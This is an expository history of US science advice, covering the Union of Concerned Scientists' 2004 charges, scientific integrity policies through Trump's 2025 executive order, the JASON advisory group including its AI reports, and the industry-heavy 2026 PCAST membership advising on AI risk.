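On 18 February 2004 the Union of Concerned Scientists accused the George W. Bush administration of suppressing and distorting research and of stacking advisory panels. According to Physics Today's *Bush Administration Accused of Misusing Science* (2004), the union had commissioned a report in June 2003, and about 20 scientists, some of them former officials, decided at a closed meeting that autumn to add a public statement. Sixty-two scientists signed it, including 20 Nobel laureates. Others declined because they disliked its blunt language or thought signing would make them less effective.

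John Marburger, OSTP's director, was a physicist who had run Brookhaven National Laboratory. On 2 April he called the charges "wrong and misleading" and answered them one by one. His full reply is attached to a later testimony to Congress, *Testimony of James L. Connaughton* (Connaughton, 2007). Three of the disputes show that both sides' cases were uneven.

#### The missing climate section

In 2003 the EPA was preparing a general report on the environment, with four pages on climate change. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Scientific Integrity in Policymaking* (2004), two White House offices demanded major changes. They wanted the EPA to delete a temperature record covering 1,000 years, remove a reference to a National Academy of Sciences review that the White House had requested, and cite a discredited study that the American Petroleum Institute had partly funded. EPA staff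 warned in an internal memo, which the union obtained, that the edits would insert uncertainty "where there is essentially none". They dropped the section instead of publishing the altered version.

Marburger replied that an ordinary review had found the draft too simple for such a complex subject, and that the EPA's administrator had therefore left it out and referred readers to a 205-page plan for federal climate research. But that plan came out a month after the EPA's report, and its main purpose was to set priorities for future research. Marburger did not address the specific edits in the memo.

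He had a better answer to the union's broader claim that the administration had hidden the human role in warming. In a June 2001 speech, Bush had cited the academy's view that human activity was largely responsible for the rise in greenhouse gases. But that speech makes the editing harder to defend, because the White House had asked the EPA to remove a reference to a review by the same academy.

James Connaughton submitted Marburger's reply at a congressional hearing in 2007. He chaired the Council on Environmental Quality, one of the two offices that had demanded the changes. At the same hearing, his former chief of staff, Philip Cooney, acknowledged editing government climate reports. Cooney had worked for the American Petroleum Institute before he joined the White House. The evidence of an attempt to alter findings is strong in this case.

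#### The lead panel

In 2002 a committee that advised the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on lead poisoning in children was due to discuss lowering the agency's threshold for lead poisoning, then 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. A few weeks before the meeting, the health secretary, Tommy Thompson, rejected the CDC's nominees to the committee. His office named five others, at least two of whom had financial ties to the lead industry. One of them, William Banner, had testified for a paint company that no study adequately linked lead levels below 70 micrograms to cognitive problems. A former chair of the committee told the union that no health secretary had ever before rejected the agency's nominations.

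Marburger denied any link between the appointments and the standard, since the committee's working group was not considering the guidelines when the new members arrived. A year later the CDC decided to keep the threshold, for reasons with some scientific merit. Doctors had no treatment for children with levels between 1 and 10 micrograms, and laboratory error was typically 2 micrograms either way. The agency preferred to keep children away from lead in the first place. Eleven of the committee's twelve members were receptive to this approach.

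That near-unanimity proves little, because the dispute was about who had chosen the members. But the union did not show that the original nominees would have changed the standard, and it acknowledged in a footnote that government ethics officials had found no conflict of interest that legally barred the two members from serving. The CDC did adopt a lower reference value, 5 micrograms, in 2012, but by then it had another decade of research. The evidence shows that Thompson's office replaced the agency's choices with people more congenial to industry, but not that this changed the result.

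#### The Missouri River

The union's case was weaker on the Missouri River. In 2000, biologists at the Fish and Wildlife Service concluded that the river needed more natural, seasonal flows to protect a fish and two birds. Farmers and barge owners wanted a steady flow. In 2003, the Interior Department brought in a new group, which a senior official called a "SWAT team", to revise the biologists' opinion. The union treated this as an effort to get a different answer.

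Marburger explained that the Army Corps of Engineers had proposed a new plan for managing the river, so the law required a new opinion. Court orders had cut the time for it from 135 days to 45. Seven of the group's 15 members had worked on the 2000 opinion, and the two career officials in charge wrote that their superiors had not contacted them. The group still found that the plan jeopardized the pallid sturgeon, and it kept most of the earlier protective measures. Some suspicion remains because officials had chosen the group, but this answer is much better than the one Marburger gave on the EPA's climate pages.

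#### Loyalty tests and empty seats

Several scientists complained of political questions during vetting. William Miller, a prominent addiction psychologist, said an official considering him for a drug abuse panel had asked whether he voted for Bush. Marburger replied that the National Institute on Drug Abuse had turned Miller down, and that the health secretary's office had recommended him. That reply does not settle whether anyone had asked Miller about his vote. Marburger also pointed out that he himself was a lifelong Democrat. His appointment shows that the White House did not require party loyalty for every post, though officials may still have required it for some.

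Soon after taking office, the new administration dismissed a State Department panel on arms control chaired by Richard Garwin, the former PSAC member, and promised him that a new panel would replace it. Marburger answered in 2004 that the panel had simply reached the end of its two-year charter, and that the department had authorised a new one and was considering members. According to the union's later account, *Arms Control Panel Dismissed*, the department did not appoint the new members until 2005. The department therefore went without the panel's advice for about four years, though nobody had formally decided to stop seeking it.

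*Politics and Science Do Mix*, an opinion article in the *Los Angeles Times*, was sceptical of the union's report. The article faulted the union for mixing serious charges with trivia, and for attacking one OSTP official's lack of scientific training without mentioning that Marburger and another senior official were distinguished scientists. It also argued that the Clinton administration had sometimes overstated the science on warming and had favoured critics of industry for advisory boards. It described the whole quarrel as legitimate policy disputes. That is fair for much of the argument over panels, but not for the EPA case, where officials tried to change an account of the evidence.

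#### Marburger's position

Some of the charges concerned Marburger's own office, so he was not a neutral judge. Rosina Bierbaum, who worked at OSTP under Clinton and during Bush's first year, said the White House had excluded OSTP's best climate scientists from its inner discussions. Marburger replied by naming three respected federal scientists who had taken part. Two worked for the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and the third for the Energy Department, so their participation did not show that OSTP's own specialists had been included.

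Neal Lane, Clinton's former science adviser, told Physics Today that Marburger had "no choice but to defend the administration's actions" (*Marburger Refutes Claims That Bush Administration Misuses Science*, 2004). Lee DuBridge had been in the same position over the supersonic airliner in 1970. Senate confirmation had not removed the conflict between advising a president privately and defending that president's decisions in public.

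### Nearly two years without a director

Donald Trump took office in January 2017 but did not name an OSTP director until the summer of 2018, when he chose Kelvin Droegemeier, a University of Oklahoma meteorologist who specialised in severe storms. The Senate confirmed Droegemeier on 2 January 2019, almost two years after the inauguration, which was the longest gap since Congress created the office. Bush's delay in 2001, which had also worried scientists, lasted about nine months.

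OSTP shrank from about 135 staff at the end of the Obama administration to about 45 a year later. Michael Kratsios, a technology official with a degree in politics, led it in practice. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a committee of outside experts, had no members until October 2019.

The law required the Senate to approve a director but set no deadline for the president to nominate one. Early in 2017 Trump said he had left many government jobs unfilled because they were unnecessary, which suggests indifference more than a plan to silence science advisers in particular. Whatever the reason for a vacancy, it leaves no confirmed director to object to the president's decisions. The White House had no confirmed science adviser in June 2017, for example, when Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement.

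It is much harder to show that the vacancy changed any decision. Bush had a well-qualified director in 2003, but White House staff still tried to rewrite the EPA's climate findings. Trump had campaigned against the Paris agreement, and a director would probably not have changed his mind. The vacancy more clearly hurt everyday work, such as reviewing research budgets and coordinating agencies, which needs staff and a director with the authority to settle disagreements.

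### Scientific integrity rules, 2009–2023

In 2004 the union had urged Bush to have his science adviser draft rules against the censorship and distortion of research. Barack Obama took up the idea in a March 2009 memorandum, and in December 2010 his administration asked agencies to write scientific integrity policies. The policies typically protect scientists' freedom to publish and speak, forbid managers from altering their findings, and explain how to report violations. By the end of Obama's presidency, 24 agencies had such a policy.

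*Shielding Science*, a 2023 law journal article by Berman, found that the policies varied widely. The EPA's policy forbade managers from intimidating scientists and required the agency to choose advisory committee members for their expertise. The Commerce Department's policy covered little beyond media contact, professional development and advisory committees. Only eight agencies had a designated scientific integrity officer by 2020.

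A complaint against Scott Pruitt, Trump's first EPA administrator, exposed the main weakness of the scientific integrity policy, which was that a junior official had to handle complaints against the head of her own agency. In March 2017 Pruitt told an interviewer that he did not agree that carbon dioxide was a primary contributor to global warming. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, filed a complaint, which reached Francesca Grifo, the EPA's integrity officer and a mid-level civil servant. A review panel cleared Pruitt, finding that expressing an opinion about science did not violate the policy.

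Berman suspects that the panel avoided a fight it could not win. The decision was also defensible, because the policy existed to stop officials from interfering with scientists' work, and Pruitt had contradicted the agency's scientists without changing anything they had written. One of the union's own specialists had warned during the case that integrity officers would be overwhelmed if they had to check the accuracy of every political appointee's statements. Even a finding against Pruitt would have had little effect, because the policy gave Grifo no power to punish him and outsiders could not enforce it in court.

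The union counted 98 attacks on science during Bush's eight years (about 12 a year), 19 during Obama's eight (about 2 a year) and 206 during Trump's first four (about 52 a year). The union is an advocacy group and used its own definition of an attack, so these figures are a rough guide at best. Still, the rise under Trump is large, and it happened while the Obama-era policies were in force.

Courts provided a stronger check on some decisions. An agency must follow set procedures and give reasons when it makes or withdraws a regulation, and judges can strike down the decision if it doesn't. By one count that Berman cites, Trump's agencies lost 192 such cases and won 54. In one of them, a Montana court rejected an EPA rule that would have restricted the agency's use of public health data. But judges can act only after someone sues over a decision that courts can review, so an altered report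 that leads to no regulation may never reach a court.

### Objections to Biden's version

Joe Biden ordered a review of the policies a week after he took office. A task force of 48 experts from 29 agencies reported in January 2022, and a second report a year later contained a model policy for every agency. It also created a committee, made up partly of agencies' integrity officers, that could examine complaints about senior officials. The committee was a direct response to cases like Pruitt's, since members from several agencies could share the risk of investigating an agency head.

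Many advocates for scientists welcomed these changes but objected that the reports did not specify what would happen to officials who broke the rules. The second report said only that agencies should clearly state the consequences. Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, a group that supports government whistleblowers, argued that weak policies might be worse than none, because scientists would rely on protection that did not exist.

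Conservatives raised a different objection. Bill Posey, a Florida Republican, opposed a bill to write the policies into law because it would give civil servants more authority. Some legal scholars go further, arguing that the Constitution gives the president control over everything the executive branch does at its own discretion. On that view, rules that shield civil servants from political appointees weaken the only officials voters can hold responsible. The argument is reasonable for policy decisions but much less persuasive for scientific findings, because voters cannot judge a president's choices if the president can also change the evidence behind those choices.

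The bill, the Scientific Integrity Act, would have made the policies harder for a later president to revoke. Paul Tonko, a New York Democrat, has introduced a version in every recent Congress, but none has passed. The 2025 version had 116 other Democratic sponsors and one Republican. Pielke (2025), in *Trump vs Biden on Science Integrity*, supports legislation of this kind but thinks that neither party wants to increase Congress's power over a president from its own party.

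### The "gold standard science" order

Soon after returning to office, Trump replaced Biden's approach with the executive order *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (2025), signed on 23 May. Its stated aims are to restore public trust and base federal decisions on impartial evidence. It lists nine criteria for government science, including that research be reproducible, transparent, open about uncertainty, subject to unbiased peer review and free of conflicts of interest. Agencies must publish the data and models behind their most influential findings where the law allows, and must protect employees who hold dissenting scientific views.

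The order accuses the Biden administration of misusing science and gives three main examples. The CDC accepted edits from a teachers' union to its guidance on reopening schools during the pandemic. Agencies relied on a climate scenario with implausibly high coal use. The fisheries service used a worst-case projection for the North Atlantic right whale that it believed was "very likely" wrong, and an appeals court overturned its opinion. The whale case is the best supported because judges had already examined it.

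The complaint that an agency had borrowed the teachers' union's wording resembles one that scientists had made against Bush. In 2004 the EPA published a proposed rule on mercury with at least a dozen paragraphs copied, sometimes word for word, from industry lawyers. Marburger admitted that this should not have happened, but noted that the passages concerned law and the classification of coal, not the science.

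Pielke finds that the two parties' policies share most of their principles and differ mainly in whom they distrust. Democrats want to protect career scientists from political appointees, while Republicans suspect those scientists of shaping research to suit their own politics. He cites data showing that registered Democrats outnumbered Republicans by about two to one in the civil service during Trump's first term. He notes that this does not show that civil servants' work is biased, any more than a Republican majority among veterans makes the armed forces unreliable.

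The most important change is in enforcement. Each agency head must choose a "senior appointee", defined in the order as a political appointee, to oversee complaints about the use of science. That person may consult scientists when setting up the complaints process but does not have to. The process is the "sole and exclusive means" of handling alleged violations unless another law requires otherwise, so a scientist who believes that political staff have altered a finding must complain through a process run by a political appointee. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

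The order also cancelled changes that agencies had made under Biden and temporarily restored the policies in force on 19 January 2021, the last full day of Trump's first term. Many of those policies dated from the Obama years, so scientists kept some written protections but lost the newer enforcement measures. The order overrides the older policies wherever the two conflict.

### Critics, supporters and the order in practice

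In *Restoring Gold Standard Science executive order directly confronts the reproducibility crisis*, Marlo Lewis of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, welcomed the order as a "sea-change in national policy". Many scientists worry that researchers cannot reproduce published results, and few would object to the nine criteria. FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science societies, disputed the order's premise that trust had collapsed. Its *Executive Order ‘Restoring Gold Standard Science’* (2025) cited surveys showing that confidence in scientists was below its pre-pandemic level but had started to recover.

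The Union of Concerned Scientists focused on independence. In *With New Guidance, Trump Administration Deceptively Targets Scientific Integrity*, Barbati-Dajches (2025) objects that neither the order nor OSTP's June 2025 guidance contains the word "independent". She also criticises the guidance for failing to protect scientists from censorship or retaliation. This criticism applies more to the guidance than to the order, which tells agencies to protect people with alternative scientific opinions. Her concern about political oversight is better founded, since the order's text confirms it.

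Another clause, which could affect advice about rare disasters, lets agencies rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" assumptions only where the law requires it or the assumptions are otherwise pertinent to the decision. This would discourage the kind of error made in the whale case. But an official could also use it to dismiss a severe risk whose probability nobody can estimate well, which is how many experts describe the gravest risks from frontier AI. Each agency head decides how far the order applies to national security work.

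Agencies had until 22 August 2025 to report what they had done. The National Institutes of Health's *Leading in Gold Standard Science* (2025) presents the order largely as a continuation of the agency's existing work, and the agency's director called such science "embedded in everything we do". The Treasury Department's *Tenets of Gold Standard Science* restates the nine criteria with explanations. These documents show that agencies adopted the order's language, but they are poor evidence of whether any agency's research improved.

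The administration's treatment of its advisers is more revealing. The energy secretary clearly chose his climate panel for its members' views, as the health secretary did with his new vaccine committee, and the administration ended other advice altogether by closing dozens of health committees. Judges intervened over the panel and the vaccine committee under the Federal Advisory Committee Act. The order could not have supported either lawsuit, because it gives outsiders no right to sue.

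In 2025 the EPA also brought its research closer to its political leadership, replacing its formerly independent research office with a unit inside the administrator's office. By June 2026 an agency official was saying that the administration's priorities swayed the EPA's research (Graham, 2026, *EPA’s research efforts are swayed by administration priorities, official says*). The EPA had announced the new unit three weeks before Trump signed the order, so the order did not cause the change. But if the unit's scientists now complain of interference, a political appointee chosen by the administrator will oversee their complaint.

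## JASON, a group that chooses its own members

JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who have done technical studies for the US government since about 1960, elects its own members. By contrast, the president appointed PSAC's members, and OTA's director answered to a board of legislators. Most of JASON's work is for the military, and much of it is classified. Its main sponsor withdrew in 2002 and again in 2019, and both times another part of the government took over as sponsor.

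### Professors with security clearances

JASON grew out of the alarm over Sputnik. Its founders included the physicist Marvin Goldberger, who later criticised the Safeguard missile defence. According to *JASON and the Bureaucrats*, an article by the government watchdog group POGO, Goldberger's wife, Mildred, found the Pentagon's name for the group, Project Sunrise, too bland and named it after the leader of the Argonauts instead.

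Puzzanghera (2002) reported in *Pentagon alienating elite science advisers* that new members need significant research achievements, tenure at a research university and a willingness to give up much of each summer. They also need security clearances. They keep their university posts, so a sponsor can end their JASON work without ending their careers. They work together in La Jolla, California, for six to eight weeks each summer. At 65 they become less active senior advisers, which makes room for younger scientists.

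In the 1960s the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, now called DARPA, gave JASON a block of money each year. The members heard briefings on the Defense Department's problems and then picked their own topics. Deitchman, who worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses when it administered JASON, writes in *An Insider's Account* that he never knew the department to refuse a topic.

Agencies now pay for studies one at a time. MITRE, a non-profit company that does research for the government, holds an umbrella contract to manage JASON, and any agency can use that contract to order a study. The CIA, the Census Bureau and the health department have done so. This gives JASON many customers, but it also means that the customer usually chooses the question JASON studies.

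No statute protects JASON, and its sponsors largely control who reads its reports. Even some unclassified reports stay private. *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* (Aftergood, 2019) describes how the Agriculture Department refused to release a 2016 study of crop production, citing the legal exemption for internal deliberations.

This secrecy makes JASON's influence hard to measure. One of the clearer cases is its review of a proposed "hafnium bomb", which its backers said would give a hand grenade the power of a small atomic bomb. Peter Zimmerman, a State Department arms control official, paid JASON $20,000 for the review. JASON found fatal flaws in the idea, and Congress soon ended the programme. This account comes from Zimmerman himself, and Congress may have had other reasons for its decision.

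Most members' names are secret too. In 2019 only the chair and vice-chair acknowledged that they were members. The chair, Russell Hemley, said the group was not beholden to defence contractors, but outsiders cannot check members' financial interests without knowing who the members are.

### Bombing and the electronic barrier

By 1966 many JASON members doubted that the bombing of North Vietnam was achieving anything. George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's former science adviser, asked Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, on their behalf whether he would welcome a study of the war, and McNamara said yes. Deitchman worked on the study and wrote about it almost 40 years later, warning that his memory might be faulty. He recalls that the group examined whether the bombing was working, whether a barrier could stop men and supplies moving south, and whether nuclear weapons could close the mountain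 passes on the supply route.

JASON found that the flow of men and supplies had greatly increased since the bombing began. In a second study in 1967, JASON concluded that the bombing had "no measurable effect" on North Vietnam's ability to support the war in the South. *Bombing as a Policy Tool in Vietnam* (1972), a Senate Foreign Relations Committee staff study, quotes the Pentagon's secret history of the war, which credited the first JASON study with a "powerful and perhaps decisive influence in McNamara's mind".

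McNamara recommended no further major escalation of the air war, though the failure of that summer's attacks on North Vietnam's oil stores was also pushing him in that direction. The bombing continued until 1968. John McNaughton, one of his senior officials, reacted differently to the JASON study. The data on enemy casualties and infiltration were too uncertain to show whether he had a winning strategy, and Deitchman remembers him treating this as a failure of the study rather than a reason to rethink the strategy.

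The members hoped that a barrier would reduce the pressure to bomb the North. Deitchman and five of them worked out the basic scheme in an afternoon. McNamara liked it, although they had told him it had about a one in twenty chance of success. He was much more hopeful in his *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, where he proposed a barrier costing about $1 billion and wrote that it "may not be fully effective at first" but could become so in time.

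The eastern part of McNamara's barrier would have fences, sensors, artillery and troops. Further west, mainly in Laos, aircraft would drop mines, along with acoustic sensors to direct bombing attacks. Scientists who had set out to find an alternative to bombing had helped to design a system for aiming bombs, and they had no control over how the military used it. Deitchman, who had helped to invent the system he was judging, says the sensors later did much to break the siege of the Marine base at Khe Sanh, but that was a different task from closing the supply route.

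JASON may have added the nuclear question on its own initiative. A member had heard a senior officer suggest using an occasional nuclear weapon to keep the enemy guessing. A group that included the physicist Freeman Dyson concluded that using such weapons could hurt the United States more than its enemy. Deitchman heard no more talk of using them in Vietnam after the study. But his interviewer, Peter Hayes, pointed to memoranda from February 1968 in which commanders considered nuclear options for Khe Sanh, so the study did not end the discussion permanently.

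Primack and von Hippel observed that official advisers rarely raise new problems. JASON could do so in 1966 because it had funding that was not tied to a particular question. The public learned of its verdict on the bombing only after newspapers obtained the Pentagon's history in 1971. Until then, JASON's members, like PSAC's missile experts, had to choose between keeping their access and speaking out.

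### The dispute over three members

In late 2001 DARPA insisted that JASON admit two Silicon Valley executives and an engineer. JASON refused because it decided that they did not meet its standards. DARPA then cancelled its contract, worth $1.5 million a year. Physics Today's *JASON Courts New Sponsor after DARPA Cancels Contract* (2002) reports that DARPA would not discuss the membership demand. This account therefore comes mainly from JASON's members, who did not name the three candidates.

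DARPA said publicly that JASON had kept its Cold War focus on physics while the agency's needs had moved to information technology. Members replied that nearly 40 per cent of them had doctorates in other fields and that the group had written ten reports on biology between 1997 and 2001. These figures show that JASON did more than physics, but also that about 60 per cent of its members were physicists. The group was also narrow in gender, with no women at first and only about a tenth in 2002.

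Several members thought DARPA wanted some control over their agenda. Others suspected a political motive, since some JASON findings on missile defence and nuclear testing conflicted with the Bush administration's positions. Nobody produced direct evidence of this, and John Marburger, Bush's science adviser, publicly defended the group.

The Pentagon supplied about 40 per cent of JASON's budget, according to the Nautilus Institute. The Energy Department and other agencies paid the rest, but much of their money reached JASON through the Pentagon contract. Losing the Pentagon's sponsorship therefore threatened the whole group, even though the other agencies still wanted its work.

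Rush Holt, the physicist and congressman, urged the House's defence committees in a letter to reinstate JASON. He argued that letting the Defense Department choose members would compromise the group's objectivity (letter printed in American Institute of Physics, *Rep. Holt Expresses Concern Over DOD Decision to Disband JASON*, 2002). On 10 May the Pentagon office that oversaw DARPA signed a $3.3 million contract with JASON for the rest of the year, and JASON did not have to admit the three candidates (Physics Today, *JASON Back in Business with New Defense Contract*, 2002).

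### The cancelled renewal of 2019

The Pentagon's research and engineering office, which had rescued JASON in 2002, dropped it in 2019. JASON's five-year umbrella contract was due to expire on 31 March. The Pentagon had invited bids for a replacement and planned to announce the winner in mid-March. On 28 March it cancelled the competition and offered a contract for a single study, which would have left other agencies with no way to order their own studies.

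The decision became public on 9 April, when Representative Jim Cooper raised it at a hearing. The department confirmed that it was ending the arrangement but did not rule out asking JASON for advice in future (Defense News' *Pentagon confirms it is ending the Jason advisory contract* (2019)). It said the move made "economic sense". JASON cost about $7 million a year, or 0.001 per cent of the Pentagon's budget, so saving money is a weak explanation. The research office refused to discuss its reasons. Aftergood saw the move as part of a wider effort to limit independent advice, and noted that the Navy had recently closed its own research advisory committee. Hemley declined to blame politics.

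The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that looks after nuclear weapons, had JASON studies under way and did not want to lose them. On 25 April it announced it would take over the contract. In June it awarded MITRE $5 million for studies of cybersecurity, the detection of nuclear explosions and the ageing of plutonium, and in January 2020 it extended the contract for up to a year, according to Defense Daily. By then the Pentagon was trying to restore its old arrangement, as Exchange Monitor's *NNSA Renews JASON Contract* reported.

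JASON survived both crises because another part of the government needed its work and could pay for it. OTA had no other customer when Congress cut its funding. JASON also had defenders in Congress, but the NNSA's unfinished studies gave that agency a practical reason to act within a month.

The Pentagon took JASON back in early 2021 under a five-year contract worth up to $47 million, for which MITRE was the only bidder. Several agencies can again order studies from JASON. The Pentagon later extended the ordering period to 27 August 2026, and in May it began looking for an organisation to manage JASON after that. HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*, a notice listed in a database of government contracts, shows that the Pentagon planned to consider only federally funded or university-affiliated research centres, because it wanted unbiased research. According to the notice, JASON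 had about 70 members.

The group's immediate future looks fairly secure. In March 2026 the Pentagon placed an order for JASON's support worth up to $7 million and running until 28 February 2027, according to HigherGov (2026). But the Pentagon initially committed only $1.6 million of that, and JASON still depends on one umbrella contract.

### What JASON wrote about AI

In 2016 the Pentagon asked JASON about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that could perform any intellectual task a human can. It made its hopes clear, writing in the assignment that "we must develop the science base" for AGI, and asked whether researchers had made the necessary breakthroughs. JASON answered, "Generally speaking, no." In *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), JASON advised the Pentagon to keep its AGI research "modest" and put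 more into AI that helps people do their jobs.

JASON's forecast was much less impressive. JASON wrote that most computer scientists considered the claimed "existential threats" from AI "at best uninformed". It also thought that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, might affect AGI "only modestly". The general-purpose models that now worry governments came out of deep learning. JASON presented some of its judgements as descriptions of the field at the time, but it gave the Pentagon little reason to prepare for such models.

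An official from the sponsoring office arranged the study's briefings, which were all unclassified and came largely from academics. JASON also cited a panel of prominent AI researchers who had found no imminent threat to humanity. So although JASON was independent of the Pentagon, it still shared the prevailing view among the experts it consulted.

Its engineering advice has aged better. JASON warned that deep learning was weak on reliability, verification and resistance to attack, because the networks were so intricate that people had little intuition for how they would fail. It told the Pentagon to test AI systems outside the range of expected behaviour. It also found that cutting-edge research was increasingly limited to large organisations with big datasets and many processors.

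A second report, in December 2017, covered AI in health care. The health department had asked what AI could do within ten years, and JASON found that AI was beginning to play a growing role in medicine. *Emerging Technology* (2018), a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, notes that automated programs could already detect skin cancer about as well as dermatologists. In *Hype to Reality*, the sponsors made a rare direct statement of JASON's influence, crediting an earlier JASON report with prompting a national plan for making health records systems work together.

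The Pentagon's description of the 2021 contract, as recorded by HigherGov, mentions studies of space systems, sensors and plutonium but not AI. The list is incomplete, and JASON may have done classified work on AI.

### Self-selection and the AI companies

JASON's model suits fields where university professors can judge the work of weapons designers and the government holds the secret data. A security clearance then gives an outsider most of what the insiders know. A clearance would not give access to a frontier AI company's records. JASON's tenure rule would also exclude most of the people who have built the leading models, much as it kept out the Silicon Valley executives in 2002. Such a group would be independent of the companies but might miss developments inside them.

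Company employees admitted as full members could elect colleagues who shared their interests, and no official could correct the balance. Self-selection preserves a group's original character, whether good or bad. Experts disagree about the gravest AI risks, and a group founded by people on one side would probably keep choosing members who agreed with them.

The Pentagon tried a very different approach in autumn 2026 with Project Meridian, a study of automated and AI-powered weapons. *Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey's new Pentagon roles raise ethics worries* (McQue and Bowman, 2026) reports that the study's recommendations could benefit Musk's company SpaceX and Luckey's company Anduril. Watchdog groups have asked a federal judge to stop the committee, accusing officials of stacking it with contractors who have conflicts of interest and people who share the officials' views (Law360, *Nonprofits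 Say Pentagon Group Flouts Transparency Law*). Musk and Luckey know the industry well, but outsiders have an obvious reason to distrust advice that could enrich them.

A workable JASON for AI would probably reserve votes for people with no financial stake in the developers, including former employees who have sold their shares. Company staff could brief the group and correct its errors without helping to choose members or write conclusions. The group would need access to unreleased models, and it would have to publish its members' interests, which JASON does not do. It would also have to work faster than JASON, which began hearing briefings for its first AI report in June 2016 and published it in January 2017. The government would still have to find someone to pick the founding members, whose selection would matter more than an ordinary appointment because they would elect their successors.

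## White House advice on AI risk, 2025–2026

JASON elects its own members, whereas the president chooses almost everyone who advises the White House on AI. Some of these advisers are officials who run agencies. Others are executives whose companies build AI models or sell the chips that run them. In October 2026 a new task force of officials began working out what the government should do about AI, and it asked the president's outside science advisers to study the risks.

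### The science office and the AI czars

Michael Kratsios, who effectively ran OSTP for part of Trump's first term, is now its director. His job covers all of science and technology, so Trump also appointed an "A.I. and crypto czar", the venture capitalist David Sacks. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), the holders of these two offices co-chair PCAST, the president's council of outside science advisers. Both men signed the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which was mainly about keeping American companies ahead of foreign rivals.

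"Czar" is an informal title. No statute creates the post, and the Senate does not confirm its holder. By March 2026, *7 of 13* (Buntz, 2026) was describing Sacks as the "outgoing" czar, but he kept his PCAST chair and his influence. In September, CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still called him a top Trump adviser on AI. Sacks said "I think this is becoming a panic" about the fear that AI could harm people.

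That month Trump said he would appoint a new czar. *New Trump AI adviser won't fix industry's problems* (Gold, 2026) interprets this as an attempt to repair the industry's public image. In early October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Senate confirms the intelligence director, and congressional committees regularly question the director, so Congress can oversee Clayton more easily than it could Sacks.

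None of the three is an AI researcher. Kratsios has a degree in politics, Sacks is an investor and Clayton is a lawyer. They therefore depend on others for technical judgement, and PCAST is the obvious source.

### Who sits on PCAST

Trump re-established PCAST by executive order in January 2025, and he can change or end it the same way. The Energy Department has traditionally funded the council, whose outside members are volunteers. The order allows up to 24 members, but Trump named none until 25 March 2026, when he appointed 13. For the fourteen months before that, as the leading AI models improved rapidly, the council had only its chairmen.

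The table sorts the 13 by their closest link to AI, using the posts listed by Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*.

| Closest link to AI | Members appointed in March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Company builds AI models | Sergey Brin (Google co-founder), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) |
| Company sells chips, servers or computing power | Safra Catz and Larry Ellison (Oracle), Michael Dell (Dell), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Lisa Su (AMD) |
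| Invests in technology companies, including AI | Marc Andreessen (Andreessen Horowitz) |
| Other business | Jacob DeWitte (nuclear power), Fred Ehrsam (cryptocurrency, neurotechnology), David Friedberg (agricultural technology), Bob Mumgaard (fusion power) |
| University research | John Martinis (quantum physics) |

Eight of the 13 therefore lead, founded, fund or supply AI companies. A looser count would reach 11 by adding Ehrsam, whom Buntz describes as a technology investor, and DeWitte and Mumgaard, whose companies hope to sell electricity to data centres.

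Martinis, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in Physics, is the only working university scientist. Su, DeWitte and Mumgaard have doctorates from MIT but run companies. None of the 13 appears to have published research on AI risk. In a 2023 essay, Andreessen dismissed the idea of AI wiping out humanity.

Earlier councils had a very different membership. Academic researchers made up 19 of the 28 members under Joe Biden, excluding the chairs, and 7 of the 13 in Trump's first term, according to Scientific American's *Trump’s new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires*. Every other council since 2001 had at least ten academic researchers. Two-thirds of Biden's council belonged to the National Academies (Mervis, 2026, *Trump’s New Science Panel Is Stuffed With High-Tech Billionaires*).

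Biden's council had more scientists but was still not an authority on frontier AI risk. Its main AI report, which it considered at a meeting in April 2024, was about using AI to speed up research. The White House's *PCAST Releases Report on Supercharging Research* (2024) shows that the risks the report covered were mostly to science, such as inaccurate or biased findings.

The order creating the current council says members "shall have diverse perspectives and expertise", as quoted in AERA's *President Trump Announces Appointments to Science and Technology Advisory Council* (2026). The Federal Advisory Committee Act also requires a fair balance of views. Trump could still bring the council closer to both standards, because the White House said in March that more appointments would follow.

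### The case for executives

The White House presented the council mainly as a way to keep the United States ahead. Sacks said it would help ensure that America "leads—and wins" in AI.

There is also a reasonable case for including industry members in a study of risk. The leaders of AI companies know things that a professor would have to ask about, such as how soon the next generation of chips will arrive or whether a proposed safeguard would be dropped to meet a product deadline. Some of these executives also have technical standing. Brin, Huang and Su are members of the National Academy of Engineering (*NAE Members Appointed to President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*, 2026). Laura Greene, a physicist who served on Biden's council, called Martinis and Su "outstanding, both in science and technology".

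This is a better argument for having industry members than for choosing so many chief executives. Taylor notes that the industry members of earlier councils were usually technical staff, such as chief technology officers and heads of research. Nvidia was represented under Biden by its chief scientist, William Dally, and is now represented by its chief executive, Huang. A chief scientist also has an interest in the company's success, but spends more time on the technology and is not the person shareholders hold responsible for profits.

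The council's knowledge of frontier models is also patchy. Five of the eight members with close links to AI come from companies that mainly sell equipment or computing power, so they probably know more about chip demand than about how a model behaves in a safety test. No member comes from OpenAI or Anthropic. Goldman (2026), in *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council*, pointed out that Trump had passed over Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Elon Musk.

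### Conflicts of interest

All eight could lose money if the government limited the training or release of powerful models, but their interests differ. Meta and Google would have to comply with any rule on releasing models, while an investor in start-ups may worry more about rules that only large companies can afford to follow. These differences give some protection against advice that favours one company, but none against a shared preference for light regulation.

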